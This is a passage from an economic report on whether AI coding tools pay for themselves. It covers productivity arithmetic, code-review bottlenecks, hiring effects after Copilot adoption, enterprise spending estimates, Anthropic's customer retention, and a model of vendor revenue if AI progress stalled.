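These shares come from LinkedIn job descriptions, not timesheets. Few people list meetings and email there, so coding probably takes up less of the week than the table suggests. Even if coding takes up 47 percent of an engineer's time, a cut in coding time as large as the one in Google's trial would save only 10 percent of their total time.

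The same calculation helps in judging what developers report. A developer who spends 30 percent of a 40-hour week coding codes for 12 hours. To save ten of them, she would have to code six times as fast. If she spent 47 percent of her week coding, about twice as fast would be enough. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a yearly survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten hours or more a week fell from 68 percent to 26 percent in a year, although the models improved. Perhaps the earlier answers were too high, or perhaps checking AI's work now takes up more of the time it saves. Engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

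The formula assumes that the other work takes as long as before, but it could take less time or more. Agents can also help with testing and documents. If AI doubled coding speed and cut the time spent on the other 70 percent of the job by 10 percent, output would rise 28 percent instead of 18. If the other work took 10 percent longer because people had more code to check, output would rise only 9 percent. If it took about 21 percent longer, the gain would disappear.

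### Code that waits for review

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's DORA research programme on software teams, describes how the gain can disappear. A developer with an AI assistant writes code much faster, but the code "simply piles up" in front of manual security reviews or unreliable release systems.

Queues like this lengthen faster than the work that feeds them. If changes arrive at random at an average of *a* a day, and a team can review an average of *m* a day with review times that also vary at random, a change spends an average of

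1/(*m* − *a*)

days in review, including the wait. A team that can review ten changes a day and receives eight takes half a day over each. If AI raises the flow by 18 percent, to about 9.4 a day, the average rises to 1.7 days. Once more than ten arrive each day, the backlog grows until someone reviews faster or developers submit less.

Changes are also getting bigger. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) reports that the average pull request grew from 42 to 72 lines. If review time grew in proportion, a team that could review ten changes a day would manage fewer than six. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, warns that reviewers may approve large changes without reading them properly. That would clear the queue but increase the risk of bugs reaching customers.

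Recent industry data fit this account. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from CircleCI, whose software runs automated code checks, summarises 22 million such runs from August 2026. Daily activity on code that developers had not yet merged had risen 40 percent since the first quarter. Checks were finishing faster and succeeding more often than at the start of the year, yet most teams were not shipping faster. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a JetBrains report in which teams also described pressure on reviews.

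Faros AI, another seller of measurement tools, reported in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that developers using AI completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, while company-wide delivery stayed flat. That is about 64 percent more pull requests per task, so much of the apparent gain in output was work split into more pieces, each of which someone had to review. All three companies sell remedies for slow delivery, so they have a reason to publicise the problem.

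Firms can add capacity at the stages that slow delivery, though that costs money too. Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company then reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases. A calculation of Spotify's return should include the cost of that work as well as of the tokens.

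### Faster releases, more failures

DORA's latest annual survey, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), supports both sides of the argument. It draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It measures *throughput* by how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures *instability* by the share of releases that need an urgent fix and the share that a team makes only because something broke.

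In 2024, DORA found that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower software delivery throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability, according to TechTarget. In 2025, the association with throughput turned positive, but greater AI use was still associated with more instability. DORA measured outcomes differently that year, so the sizes of the associations aren't comparable. Of the ten outcomes it studied in 2025, only developers' sense of their own effectiveness was more strongly linked to AI use than instability was.

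These are associations in survey answers. DORA compares people who have the same traits, environment and processes but use AI to different degrees (RedMonk, 2025). A team that already released more often might also have adopted AI sooner, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out.

In DORA's interpretation, AI amplifies whatever a firm already does well or badly. In the report's foreword, the author Gene Kim gives an example from Adidas. Teams that could test and release their software independently reported productivity gains of 20 to 30 percent. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central business systems, and who waited longer for test results, saw little or no benefit. An average gain across a company like that would not describe either group.

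DORA's 2026 report includes examples that can be used to estimate the cost of instability. In one, a company with $100 million in annual revenue releases six more features a year. A third of them succeed, and each success raises revenue by 0.5 percent, for a total of nearly $1 million. In another, releases rise from 50 to 56 a year, and the share that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the annual cost of downtime rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million. The extra $344,000 would cancel about a third of the revenue from the new features. The hourly cost looks high for a company that takes in about $11,400 an hour, and a lower figure would shrink the loss.

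Both sums are small beside DORA's estimate of the value of saved time. The example company gains $11 million because its developers, at $176,000 each, save as many hours as about 62 people work. DORA counts this as avoided hiring and advises firms not to cut staff. Most of the return in the example therefore depends on whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer people.

### Hiring after Copilot

Raymond and Dillon studied that question at 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 45 million people worldwide and 38 percent of American programmers. They matched GitHub's records of which firms bought Copilot with employment data that Revelio Labs compiles largely from LinkedIn profiles.

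A simple comparison of firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers were larger and had hired more heavily in the 2021 technology boom, then slowed hiring more sharply in 2022, before GitHub launched Copilot for large firms. When Raymond and Dillon made this comparison, buyers' technical hiring appeared to fall by 10 percent after late 2022, while their technical headcount appeared to rise by nearly 7 percent. These results could be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

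They solved this by using the dates of contract reviews. Every firm in the sample stored its code with GitHub before the January 2023 launch. GitHub's sales staff meet these customers at scheduled reviews to adjust their contracts. In a large firm, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool, and a review already brings them together. A firm with a review in February 2023 was therefore likely to buy Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, although GitHub had set both dates before the launch.

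The review dates work somewhat like random assignment in a trial, because planning to hire fewer programmers did not get a firm an earlier review. If firms hire less after their reviews than similar firms still waiting for theirs, Copilot is a plausible cause, as long as the review affects hiring in no other way. Raymond and Dillon found that among firms without Copilot, about 4 percent bought it in each month before their review, and that purchases jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting.

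The researchers also checked whether reviews might affect hiring in other ways. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, so annual budgeting does not seem to explain the result. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after the later reviews, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had pursued the biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the estimates.

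A year after review, firms hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month than firms still waiting. For firms that bought earlier because of the review, Raymond and Dillon scaled this fall up by the difference in adoption, much as Cui and colleagues did in the Copilot trials. The monthly change was −0.079 in logarithms, and

−0.079/0.193 = −0.41

which is a fall of about 34 percent. The same method applied to quarterly data gives their main estimate, a 29 percent fall in technical hiring.

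The 95 percent interval for the 29 percent estimate includes zero, running from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The interval for the 7.6 percent estimate, about 0.5 to 14 percent, barely excludes zero. The evidence that Copilot reduced hiring is reasonable, but the evidence on the size of the reduction is much weaker.

Entry-level programmers bore most of the reduction. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent among firms that adopted because of a review, while Raymond and Dillon detected no fall for experienced software engineers. Firms became choosier about experienced engineers. New hires in those jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Junior programmers had gained most in several trials, but firms still hired fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon suggest that firms can separate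 coding from the rest of a junior job more easily than from a senior one, which combines it with design and judgement.

Raymond and Dillon detected no change in separations, which include resignations and layoffs, or in total technical headcount over the first year. Hiring is small compared with the existing workforce. The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot, and a 29 percent fall reduces that to about 39. Sixteen fewer hires is less than 0.2 percent of a workforce of about 8,300, though nearly 2 percent of the firm's 823 technical workers.

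Hiring sixteen fewer people in a single quarter would save a firm $1.6 million a year if each would have cost $100,000 a year. Licences for all 823 technical workers would cost about $385,000 a year at today's price of $39 a month each. But the firm gains only if the smaller team produces as much software as the larger one would have, and Raymond and Dillon had no data on how much software firms produced. Managers may also have hired less because they expected AI to raise productivity, whether or not it had done so.

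The study's data end in June 2025, before agents spread, so they cover a period when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Agents might reduce hiring further, or they might allow so many new projects that firms hire more. The findings apply to large, established companies, not start-ups. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which supplied the data. A finding that Copilot reduces entry-level hiring doesn't obviously make Microsoft look good, though a finance chief might see it as a reason to buy Copilot.

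### What companies say about profit

If saved hours led to lower costs or higher sales, profits should eventually rise. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had added something to their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes), about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of that profit to AI and also called its effect significant.

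The profit question covered every use of AI, from customer service to marketing, but Tinkoff and colleagues also asked about particular functions. Of respondents whose firms used AI in software engineering, about 33 percent said it had lowered that function's costs over the past year, most of them by 10 percent or less. About 31 percent said it had raised revenue, and 11 percent put the increase above 10 percent. Most respondents therefore did not report a cost saving, and most did not report a revenue gain, even in the function where AI tools are most mature.

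A real gain of a few percent could easily go unnoticed. If AI saves 823 technical workers 4 percent of their working year, and each costs $200,000 a year, the time saved is worth about $6.6 million. That is 2.2 percent of a $300 million operating profit, and ordinary changes in sales could hide it. The time saved also adds to this year's profit only if the firm cuts costs or sells more. Only 14 percent of survey respondents said AI had helped reduce their organisation's workforce over the past year, whereas 32 percent in the previous survey had expected such a reduction.

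McKinsey's survey cannot show that AI caused the profits of its 92 "high performers". These firms spend more on AI and are more likely to have redesigned their work around it, but they may be able to afford both because they were already successful. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells advice on such redesigns. The high performers were about three times as likely as the rest to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents, so even profitable firms can find the token bill hard to bear.

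### Building software instead of buying it

Some of the return may appear outside the engineering budget. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build an equivalent with agentic coding tools. The share was 41 percent at technology companies and nearly half among the high performers.

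If a subscription costs *S* a year, and a replacement costs *B* to build and *M* a year to maintain, the replacement pays for itself in

*B*/(*S* − *M*)

years. Take a $100,000 subscription that a developer replaces in a month, using $5,000 of tokens. Building the replacement costs about $21,700. If maintaining it takes 15 percent of her time, or $30,000 a year, the firm recovers its outlay in less than four months and then saves $70,000 a year. If maintenance takes half her time, the firm saves nothing.

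Agents have greatly reduced *B*, but *M* decides whether the project is worth doing. DORA's 2026 report notes that running software costs far more than building it. The purchasing department will see the cancelled subscription at once, but engineers will do the maintenance over several years. DX is also concerned that as agents add to a firm's code, later agents have more to read and therefore use more tokens.

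The 32 percent figure does not measure how much money firms saved. A firm could answer yes if it had rejected a single feature, and Tinkoff and colleagues did not report whether the replacements worked or how their costs compared with those of the rejected products. The answers do show that coding agents have become a common alternative to buying, which may help firms negotiate lower prices when they do buy.

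### Better products and the accounts

Supporters of the spending object that the gain should be sought in what a firm produces rather than in lower costs. A firm that uses the freed hours to improve its products will not see its engineering costs fall, and they may even rise as it spends more on tokens. DORA recommends using the time this way rather than cutting jobs. Spotify's doubled flow of changes could be a large gain even if its payroll stayed the same, and Google has said it would keep hiring engineers because AI lets it take on more work.

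The objection is correct about cost accounts, but it doesn't fully explain the McKinsey result. Operating profit is revenue minus costs, so a product that brought in more money would raise it. If a real gain doesn't show up in profit, it must be too recent or too small to notice, or it must go to customers. Customers could well get much of it. If every music service improves its app with AI, none can easily charge more, but a service that failed to keep up might lose subscribers. AI spending would then be worthwhile for a service that kept up even if its profit never rose, because its profit would otherwise have fallen. Its accounts wouldn't show this, since they don't record which sales it would have lost without AI.

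That possibility makes the argument hard to disprove, so it needs evidence of better products, not just more code. Based on earlier research, DORA assumes that only about a third of released features raise revenue. If so, a firm that releases 50 features a year and increases its output by 18 percent would release nine more, and about three of those would raise revenue. The number would be lower if the firm has already pursued its best ideas.

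Even a few successful features can bring in enough to cover the spending on AI tools. In DORA's example, six extra features bring in nearly $1 million a year, which would cover the token bills of 55 developers at $1,500 a month each. A company with 500 developers on the same budget would spend $9 million a year, and to cover that it would need about nine times as much from new features, lower costs or cancelled subscriptions.

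Raymond and Dillon's results suggest that large firms did not use the first generation of tools mainly to expand. If cheaper coding had led them to take on many more projects, the extra work would have supported hiring. But hiring fell, so any expansion in the first year was too small to offset whatever made firms want fewer junior programmers. Companies need time to find new projects, though, and since the data ended, agents have made much larger projects affordable.

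## How many large firms buy, and how much they spend

Most companies cannot yet trace a profit to AI coding tools, but they keep buying them, and their spending is growing much faster than the number of buyers. A firm that spends more each quarter presumably expects a benefit, so its spending is some evidence that the tools are useful. That evidence is weaker if the firm is only experimenting, or if its developers use the tools because a manager told them to.

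### From one licence to daily use

Surveys often count a firm as an adopter once it has any licence. By that standard, large firms took up AI coding tools quickly. In Raymond and Dillon's study of hiring, 62 percent of the large GitHub customers had Copilot by mid-2025. Copilot was an easy purchase for these firms because they already kept their code on GitHub, so other large firms were probably less likely to have it. Some firms without Copilot will have bought a rival tool instead.

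A firm with a licence may have bought seats for everyone or for a few dozen people, and many of them may ignore the tool, as most of Microsoft's developers did at first in its Copilot trial. Surveys of developers give a better measure of use. In DORA's 2025 survey of technology professionals, 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, and the median respondent spent about two hours a day with it. But chat and agents differ so much in cost that even daily use is a poor guide to what a firm spends.

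Fewer firms have put agents into wide use. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 31 percent of larger enterprises were scaling coding agents. The gap between 62 and 31 percent suggests that many large firms have a coding tool but don't rely on agents, though the samples are too different for the gap to measure how many.

A few heavy users can cost a firm more than all its licences. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 developers each use $1,500 of tokens a month, those tokens cost $900,000 a year, about four times the price of $19-a-month licences for all 1,000.

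Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, found the same pattern in its survey of American companies. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the share of enterprises paying for AI of any kind rose from 55 to 65 percent in a year. Over the same period, average spending rose to 4.7 times its earlier level, while median spending rose to only 2.2 times. Most of the growth therefore came from firms that were already paying, and a minority of them increased their spending much faster than the rest.

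### Menlo's $34 billion

Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimated that companies spend $34.0 billion a year on AI coding tools, 7.7 times as much as a year earlier, which implies a total of about $4.4 billion in 2025. Spending on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rose from about $1 billion to $24 billion, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the increase. Spending on other tools grew 2.9 times, to about $10 billion. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, names Cursor, Cognition and Factory as the leaders among these other tools, along with app builders such as Lovable.

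Coding is the largest item in Menlo's $77.3 billion market for AI applications, ahead of chatbots at $25.0 billion. Coding also makes up about a fifth of the $176.8 billion that Menlo counts as "deployment", or spending on using AI rather than developing models.

Menlo based these estimates on a survey and a bottom-up analysis, which usually means adding up what individual sellers earn. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for Menlo between 8 and 26 September. According to Rojas, the respondents oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is about 2 percent of the $176.8 billion total, so that figure must rest mainly on the bottom-up analysis.

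Sources disagree on whether the totals cover the United States or the world. 岳 calls them global, while Rojas describes coding as the largest category of AI spending "in the country". A worldwide total fits the sellers' revenue better. Menlo attributes $122.7 billion to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. Anthropic's worldwide revenue from all customers was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $68 billion a year. If Menlo's figure covered only American firms, OpenAI and Google would have to earn about $55 billion a year from them, even if all of Anthropic's revenue came from American businesses. That looks unlikely, because Menlo puts Google's share of enterprise spending on direct access to models at only 9 percent.

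The $34.0 billion is also an annualized figure. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) presents Menlo's overall total as enterprise spending for 2026, but THE Journal points out that it is the annual rate reached by September. If coding expenditure grew by the same percentage each month, from an annual rate of $4.4 billion at the start of January to $34.0 billion at the end of September, firms spent only about $11 billion over those nine months. If the rate then stayed flat through December, the total for 2026 would be about $19 billion.

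Assuming the same steady growth, Menlo's figure would have been about $11 billion at the end of April, in line with Gartner's estimate of $9.8 billion to $11 billion for that month. The two may therefore agree about the spring, even though Gartner's estimate is far below Menlo's later figure of $34 billion. Gartner's estimate can't be used to check growth since April.

Menlo's report discloses that the firm invests in Anthropic, and THE Journal adds that it also owns part of OpenRouter, the platform that supplied the report's data on agents. Menlo published its estimates the day after Anthropic updated its prospectus, when evidence of a large and growing market could help to sell the shares. As an investor, Menlo may also know more than outsiders about Anthropic's sales. But on the steady-growth path, spending on coding tools tripled between the end of April and the end of September, while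 Anthropic's own annualized revenue rose about 2.7 times over a longer period, from early April to the end of October. Coding could have grown faster than the rest of Anthropic's business, and Codex may have grown faster still, but the latest months of Menlo's estimate seem the least certain.

### Licences against dollars

Which product leads depends on whether one counts the firms using it or the dollars spent on it. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, describes GitHub Copilot as still the coding leader at large enterprises, 65 percent of which preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could. But Menlo attributes 96 percent of spending on AI coding tools to companies founded around AI.

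Both can be right, because a tool can be in most large firms and still account for a small share of spending. The remaining 4 percent of $34.0 billion is about $1.4 billion, which would buy nearly six million $19 Copilot seats for a year. The $24 billion spent on Claude Code and Codex would cover 1.3 million developers for a year at $1,500 a month.

### New budgets

Menlo also found that 55 percent of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets and 22 percent from existing software budgets, according to SaaStr. The other 23 percent or so came from labour and other budgets. These shares cover all business AI, so the split for coding tools may differ.

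At most about a quarter of the increase, then, came from money that firms would have spent on staff. Supporters of AI spending can take this as a sign that firms are paying for work they could not previously afford. Sceptics can answer that all spending from a new budget is an added cost until the firm sells more or saves money elsewhere.

However, new spending is hard to distinguish from money moved out of other budgets. A manager who leaves a job unfilled and spends more on agents might describe the agents' budget as new. SaaStr says it paid for its agents with money from jobs it did not refill, and the fall in hiring after firms bought Copilot suggests that others may have done something similar.

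Uber's overrun was extreme, but enterprises often spent more on AI than they had budgeted. The average enterprise spent about 2.5 times what it had planned, and the median enterprise spent about 1.2 times.

### Why estimates of one market differ twentyfold

Published estimates of the AI coding market in 2025 run from about $0.4 billion to $8 billion. Menlo's first estimate was $4 billion, according to SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?*. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes.

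Estimates of the whole AI market also vary widely. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compared estimates for 2025 that ranged from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion. Gartner counted the full price of any product with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter added $1,200 to its total. IDC, another research firm, left the same phone out of its $307 billion estimate.

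An estimate of spending on AI coding tools may include only dedicated coding assistants, or it may also count chatbots, app builders and tokens that developers buy directly. Menlo Ventures (2025) left out AI features built into existing software, as well as chips and the cost of running models in the cloud. Menlo has also changed its scope between reports. Its 2025 report put all enterprise AI spending in 2024 at $11.5 billion, but its 2026 report, which counts only deployment, puts it at $8.5 billion and lowers the 2025 total from $37 billion to $33 billion. Dividing a figure in the new report by one in the old therefore gives the wrong growth rate.

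Double counting inflates some estimates. When a firm pays Cursor, and Cursor pays Anthropic for the underlying model, adding the two companies' revenues counts part of the firm's payment twice. Resale through the big cloud companies creates the same problem on a larger scale. Dubach subtracted $11 billion for overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI, and assumed another $7 billion for Amazon and Google's sales of Anthropic's models. Wallstreetcn reports that about 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies, so the overlap has probably grown.

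Annualizing makes other estimates higher than the actual total for the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes, but its revenue for the whole year was less than $4.6 billion.

A hypothetical example shows how these choices combine. Suppose firms pay one tool maker $10 million in January, and the monthly total rises by $10 million until it reaches $120 million in December. A quarter of the money buys seats and the rest pays for tokens. The tool maker pays 60 percent of its revenue to the company that supplies its model.

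| What the estimate counts | Calculation | Market size |
|---|---|---|
| Seats only, calendar year | 25% of $780 million | $195 million |
| All payments by firms, calendar year | 10 + 20 + … + 120 | $780 million |
| All payments by firms, December annualized | 12 × $120 million | $1,440 million |
| Revenue of tool maker and model maker, December annualized | $1,440 million + 60% of $1,440 million | $2,304 million |

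Every row is arithmetically correct, yet the last figure is nearly 12 times the first. The second row is the right one to compare with a year's gains when judging whether the tools pay for themselves, because it counts each of the buyers' dollars once. The third row suits a comparison with developers' current gains.

### Customers who spend nine times as much

Anthropic's prospectus gives better evidence than market-size estimates of whether the same firms keep paying, though it covers all uses of Claude, not only coding. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by 30 September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million. Wallstreetcn reports that about 950 customers had reached $100,000 a year earlier,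 and about 20 at the end of 2023.

A customer at that level does not have to be a large firm, since six developers who each use $1,500 of tokens a month will spend $108,000 in a year. Other customers build Claude into their own products, so their bills depend on their customers' usage as well as their developers'.

A small number of customers account for much of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, a research firm that profiles technology companies, the 11,900 customers spent $26.1 billion over the twelve months, or 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue. About 10,000 of them spent less than $1 million each, so together they spent less than about $10 billion. The other 1,900 must therefore have spent at least $16 billion, or about 45 percent of revenue. The five largest accounted for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

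Investors often judge whether customers stay by *net revenue retention*, which is the amount a company's customers from a year ago pay now divided by what they paid then. The calculation includes customers who have left, at zero, but not new ones. Anthropic reported about 900 percent, so its customers of a year earlier were, as a group, paying nine times as much.

Anthropic excluded individual Claude Pro and Max subscribers from the calculation, arguing that fixed-price plans don't show the changes in use that the measure is meant to capture. Including them would probably have lowered the result, because someone who stays on the same $20 plan pays the same as a year ago.

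The average can also hide many departures. Suppose ten customers paid $100 each last year. Two have left, seven still pay $100 and one now pays $8,300. Total payments have risen from $1,000 to $9,000, which is also 900 percent retention, even though nine of the ten spend no more than before. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's figure is that lopsided, but the fast growth of a minority of firms in Menlo's survey means that few customers can expect to match the average.

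Anthropic's 900 percent retention surprised well-informed outsiders. In June, PitchBook (2026) had estimated it at 140 percent, and at most 170 percent. A company can reach 900 percent only while its customers are starting from small bills. If Anthropic's current customers multiplied their spending by nine again, they would pay it about $600 billion a year.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, the third-quarter rise would still have been only about 52 percent. Retention will take longer to show a slowdown because it compares customers' spending with a year earlier. If customers stopped increasing their spending tomorrow, retention could stay well above 100 percent for months.

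### Experiments and orders

Anthropic's customers can cut much of their spending without breaking a contract, which makes its past growth less reassuring. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Sacra reports that 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, and that it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September. That is less than its revenue in the third quarter alone.

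Some of the spending is experimental. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain, describes people inventing their own ways of working with agents, "mostly alone and often guessing". Temporal sells software for building reliable agents, so it has an interest in stressing the confusion. *Survey Says* (Goering, Witte and Elsner, 2026) covers 100 senior technology leaders surveyed for the investment firm Battery Ventures. Only 16 percent saw a positive return on more than half of their AI projects, and 94 percent said their organisation had no consistent way of judging the return. Without one, a firm may keep paying for a useless tool, or cancel a useful one when budgets tighten.

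Orders from management to use AI have also inflated some bills, as token leaderboards did at large technology companies in the spring. Nobody has published a figure for how much of the market this explains, but two facts suggest that it is not the main cause of the spending. Managers who order staff to use more tokens can budget for it, yet the average firm spent far more than it had planned. And many developers withheld tasks from METR's second trial because they did not want to do them without AI, which is hard to explain if they were using it only to please a manager.

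In June, Axios described corporate America as entering its "sticker shock phase", citing a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Several large firms capped their employees' use around the same time. Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, which is rough evidence that most of the demand had not come from leaderboards and careless experiments. The caps may have contributed to the slowdown in growth, however, and newly signed customers could have made up for older ones that cut back.

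### A market with few sellers

Demand for AI coding tools could last even if demand for any one of them did not. A few sellers receive most of the spending. Claude Code and Codex take 70 percent of coding expenditure, and Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69 percent of all deployment spending, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Amplifying (2026) tracks coding agents' work in public code. By 30 November it had attributed 225.8 million pieces of work, 83 percent of them to Claude Code and 94 percent to the top three agents. That count probably exaggerates Claude Code's lead, because it records Claude Code's individual commits (saved changes) but only some of Codex's pull requests, each of which contains one or more commits. It also leaves out the private code that large firms pay for.

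Google's share of enterprise spending on direct access to models fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year, by Menlo's estimate, while Anthropic's rose from 40 to 55 percent. Sacra cites the contract-review company Spellbook, a business customer that moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Rojas argues that buyers rarely leave, because a team builds its reviews, tests and internal tools around one model and finds it expensive to change. That may hold for a bank with hundreds of engineers on one tool, but these shifts suggest that other buyers can switch easily. Easy switching limits how far sellers can raise prices, and it means that a seller with 900 percent retention this year may not keep it next year.

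Customers also switch between one seller's models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some customers move because the new model does their work better, and others because the vendor makes it the default or charges less for it. Either way, these firms have increased their spending while better models came out every few months, so their past bills are a poor guide to what they would pay if models stopped improving.

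## What the market would be worth if AI stopped improving

A capability stall is a period in which the best available models stop improving. Vendors could still cut prices, build better tools around the same models and sign up new customers, but the market would lose the model improvements that have driven much of its growth. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models, agents' token use tripled in the week after Claude Opus 4.5 launched in November 2025, according to Menlo Ventures. Agents' use overtook people's in early February, after two more major releases, and has since grown 37-fold.

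AI could stop improving because of technical limits, if more computing power and data no longer produced better models, or because governments or the AI companies deliberately held back stronger ones. A technical limit would stop the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. If only the leading American companies slowed down deliberately, their rivals could catch up and then overtake them, but if everyone did, the leaders would keep their lead.

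### Five numbers

A rough estimate of what vendors could earn in a year from today's models needs five numbers:

revenue = developers × share with paid access × loaded cost × productivity gain × vendor share

The first three inputs give the yearly cost of the developers who have the tools. Multiplying that cost by the productivity gain gives the value the tools create, and the vendor share is the part of that value that sellers collect. The productivity gain applies to a developer's whole job, not just coding tasks.

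The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The mean was $148,100 and there were 1,687,890 such jobs, according to officeblues, a site that republishes the bureau's data. Benefits and other costs add perhaps 40 percent, which brings the average cost of a developer to about $207,000 a year, close to the $200,000 used in the earlier examples. At $200,000 each, American software developers cost their employers about $338 billion a year.

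World figures are much less certain, partly because only some counts include students, hobbyists and occasional coders. The example below assumes 10 million developers with an average loaded cost of $100,000. If 1.69 million of them are Americans who cost $200,000, the other 8.3 million cost about $80,000 on average. That looks high for countries such as India, though 10 million may be too low.

Suppose 60 percent of these developers have paid access, so the tools reach $600 billion of labour, and vendors collect a quarter of the value the tools create.

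| Productivity gain | Value created | Vendors' revenue | Left for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $18 billion | $4.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 10% | $60 billion | $15 billion | $45 billion |
| 30% | $180 billion | $45 billion | $135 billion |

Under the same assumptions about access and vendor share, vendors would earn about $5 billion a year from American developers alone at a 10 percent productivity gain.

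### Working back from $34 billion

The model also gives the productivity gain needed to justify current spending. Menlo estimates that companies now spend $34 billion a year on AI coding. Dividing that by $600 billion gives 5.7 percent, the gain at which buyers as a group break even. If vendors collect only a quarter of the value the tools create, that value has to be $136 billion a year, which requires a gain of about 23 percent.

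If the productivity gain is 10 percent, the $34 billion that buyers spend is 57 percent of the value created, and they keep the rest. That spending is about $470 a month for each of 6 million developers, many times the price of a $19 seat and well below Uber's cap.

At the trials' speedups of 12 to 25 percent, a developer who spends a third of her time coding would save 4 to 8.3 percent of her year. The 5.7 percent threshold falls inside that range, so buyers could be roughly breaking even on today's spending if the trials are a fair guide to today's tools. Vendors who kept a quarter of the value would earn only $6 billion to $12 billion. If every developer with access gained 40 percent more value, the low end of what METR's survey respondents reported, the same quarter would be worth $60 billion. Today's spending could therefore be several times what a stalled market would support, or only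 about half.

### The input that matters most

The model multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles revenue, but some could plausibly move further than others. The table starts from the $15 billion case and varies one input at a time over an assumed range.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Vendors' revenue over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 million | 5 to 20 million | $7.5 to $30 billion |
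| Share with paid access | 60% | 30% to 100% | $7.5 to $25 billion |
| Loaded cost | $100,000 | $60,000 to $150,000 | $9 to $22.5 billion |
| Productivity gain | 10% | 3% to 30% | $4.5 to $45 billion |
| Vendor share | 25% | 2.5% to 60% | $1.5 to $36 billion |

Ordinary purchases can produce vendor shares across this wide range. If a developer who costs $100,000 a year becomes 10 percent more productive, the gain is worth $10,000 a year. A seat at $19 a month takes 2.3 percent of that gain, and $500 of tokens a month takes 60 percent.

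A forecast of the stalled market depends mainly on how much more firms could gain from the same models and what share of that gain vendors could charge for. The other inputs matter far less. The number of developers is hard to estimate but would barely change during a stall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects American employment of developers and testers to grow 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, or about 1 percent a year. Paid access can grow by at most two-thirds from its starting value.

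### A value for American code

One research team estimated the value that AI coding tools create in the United States by analysing code instead of asking developers how productive they felt. The version published in *Science*, Daniotti (2026), covers more than 30 million code contributions to open-source Python projects by about 160,000 developers in six countries, 100,000 of them American.

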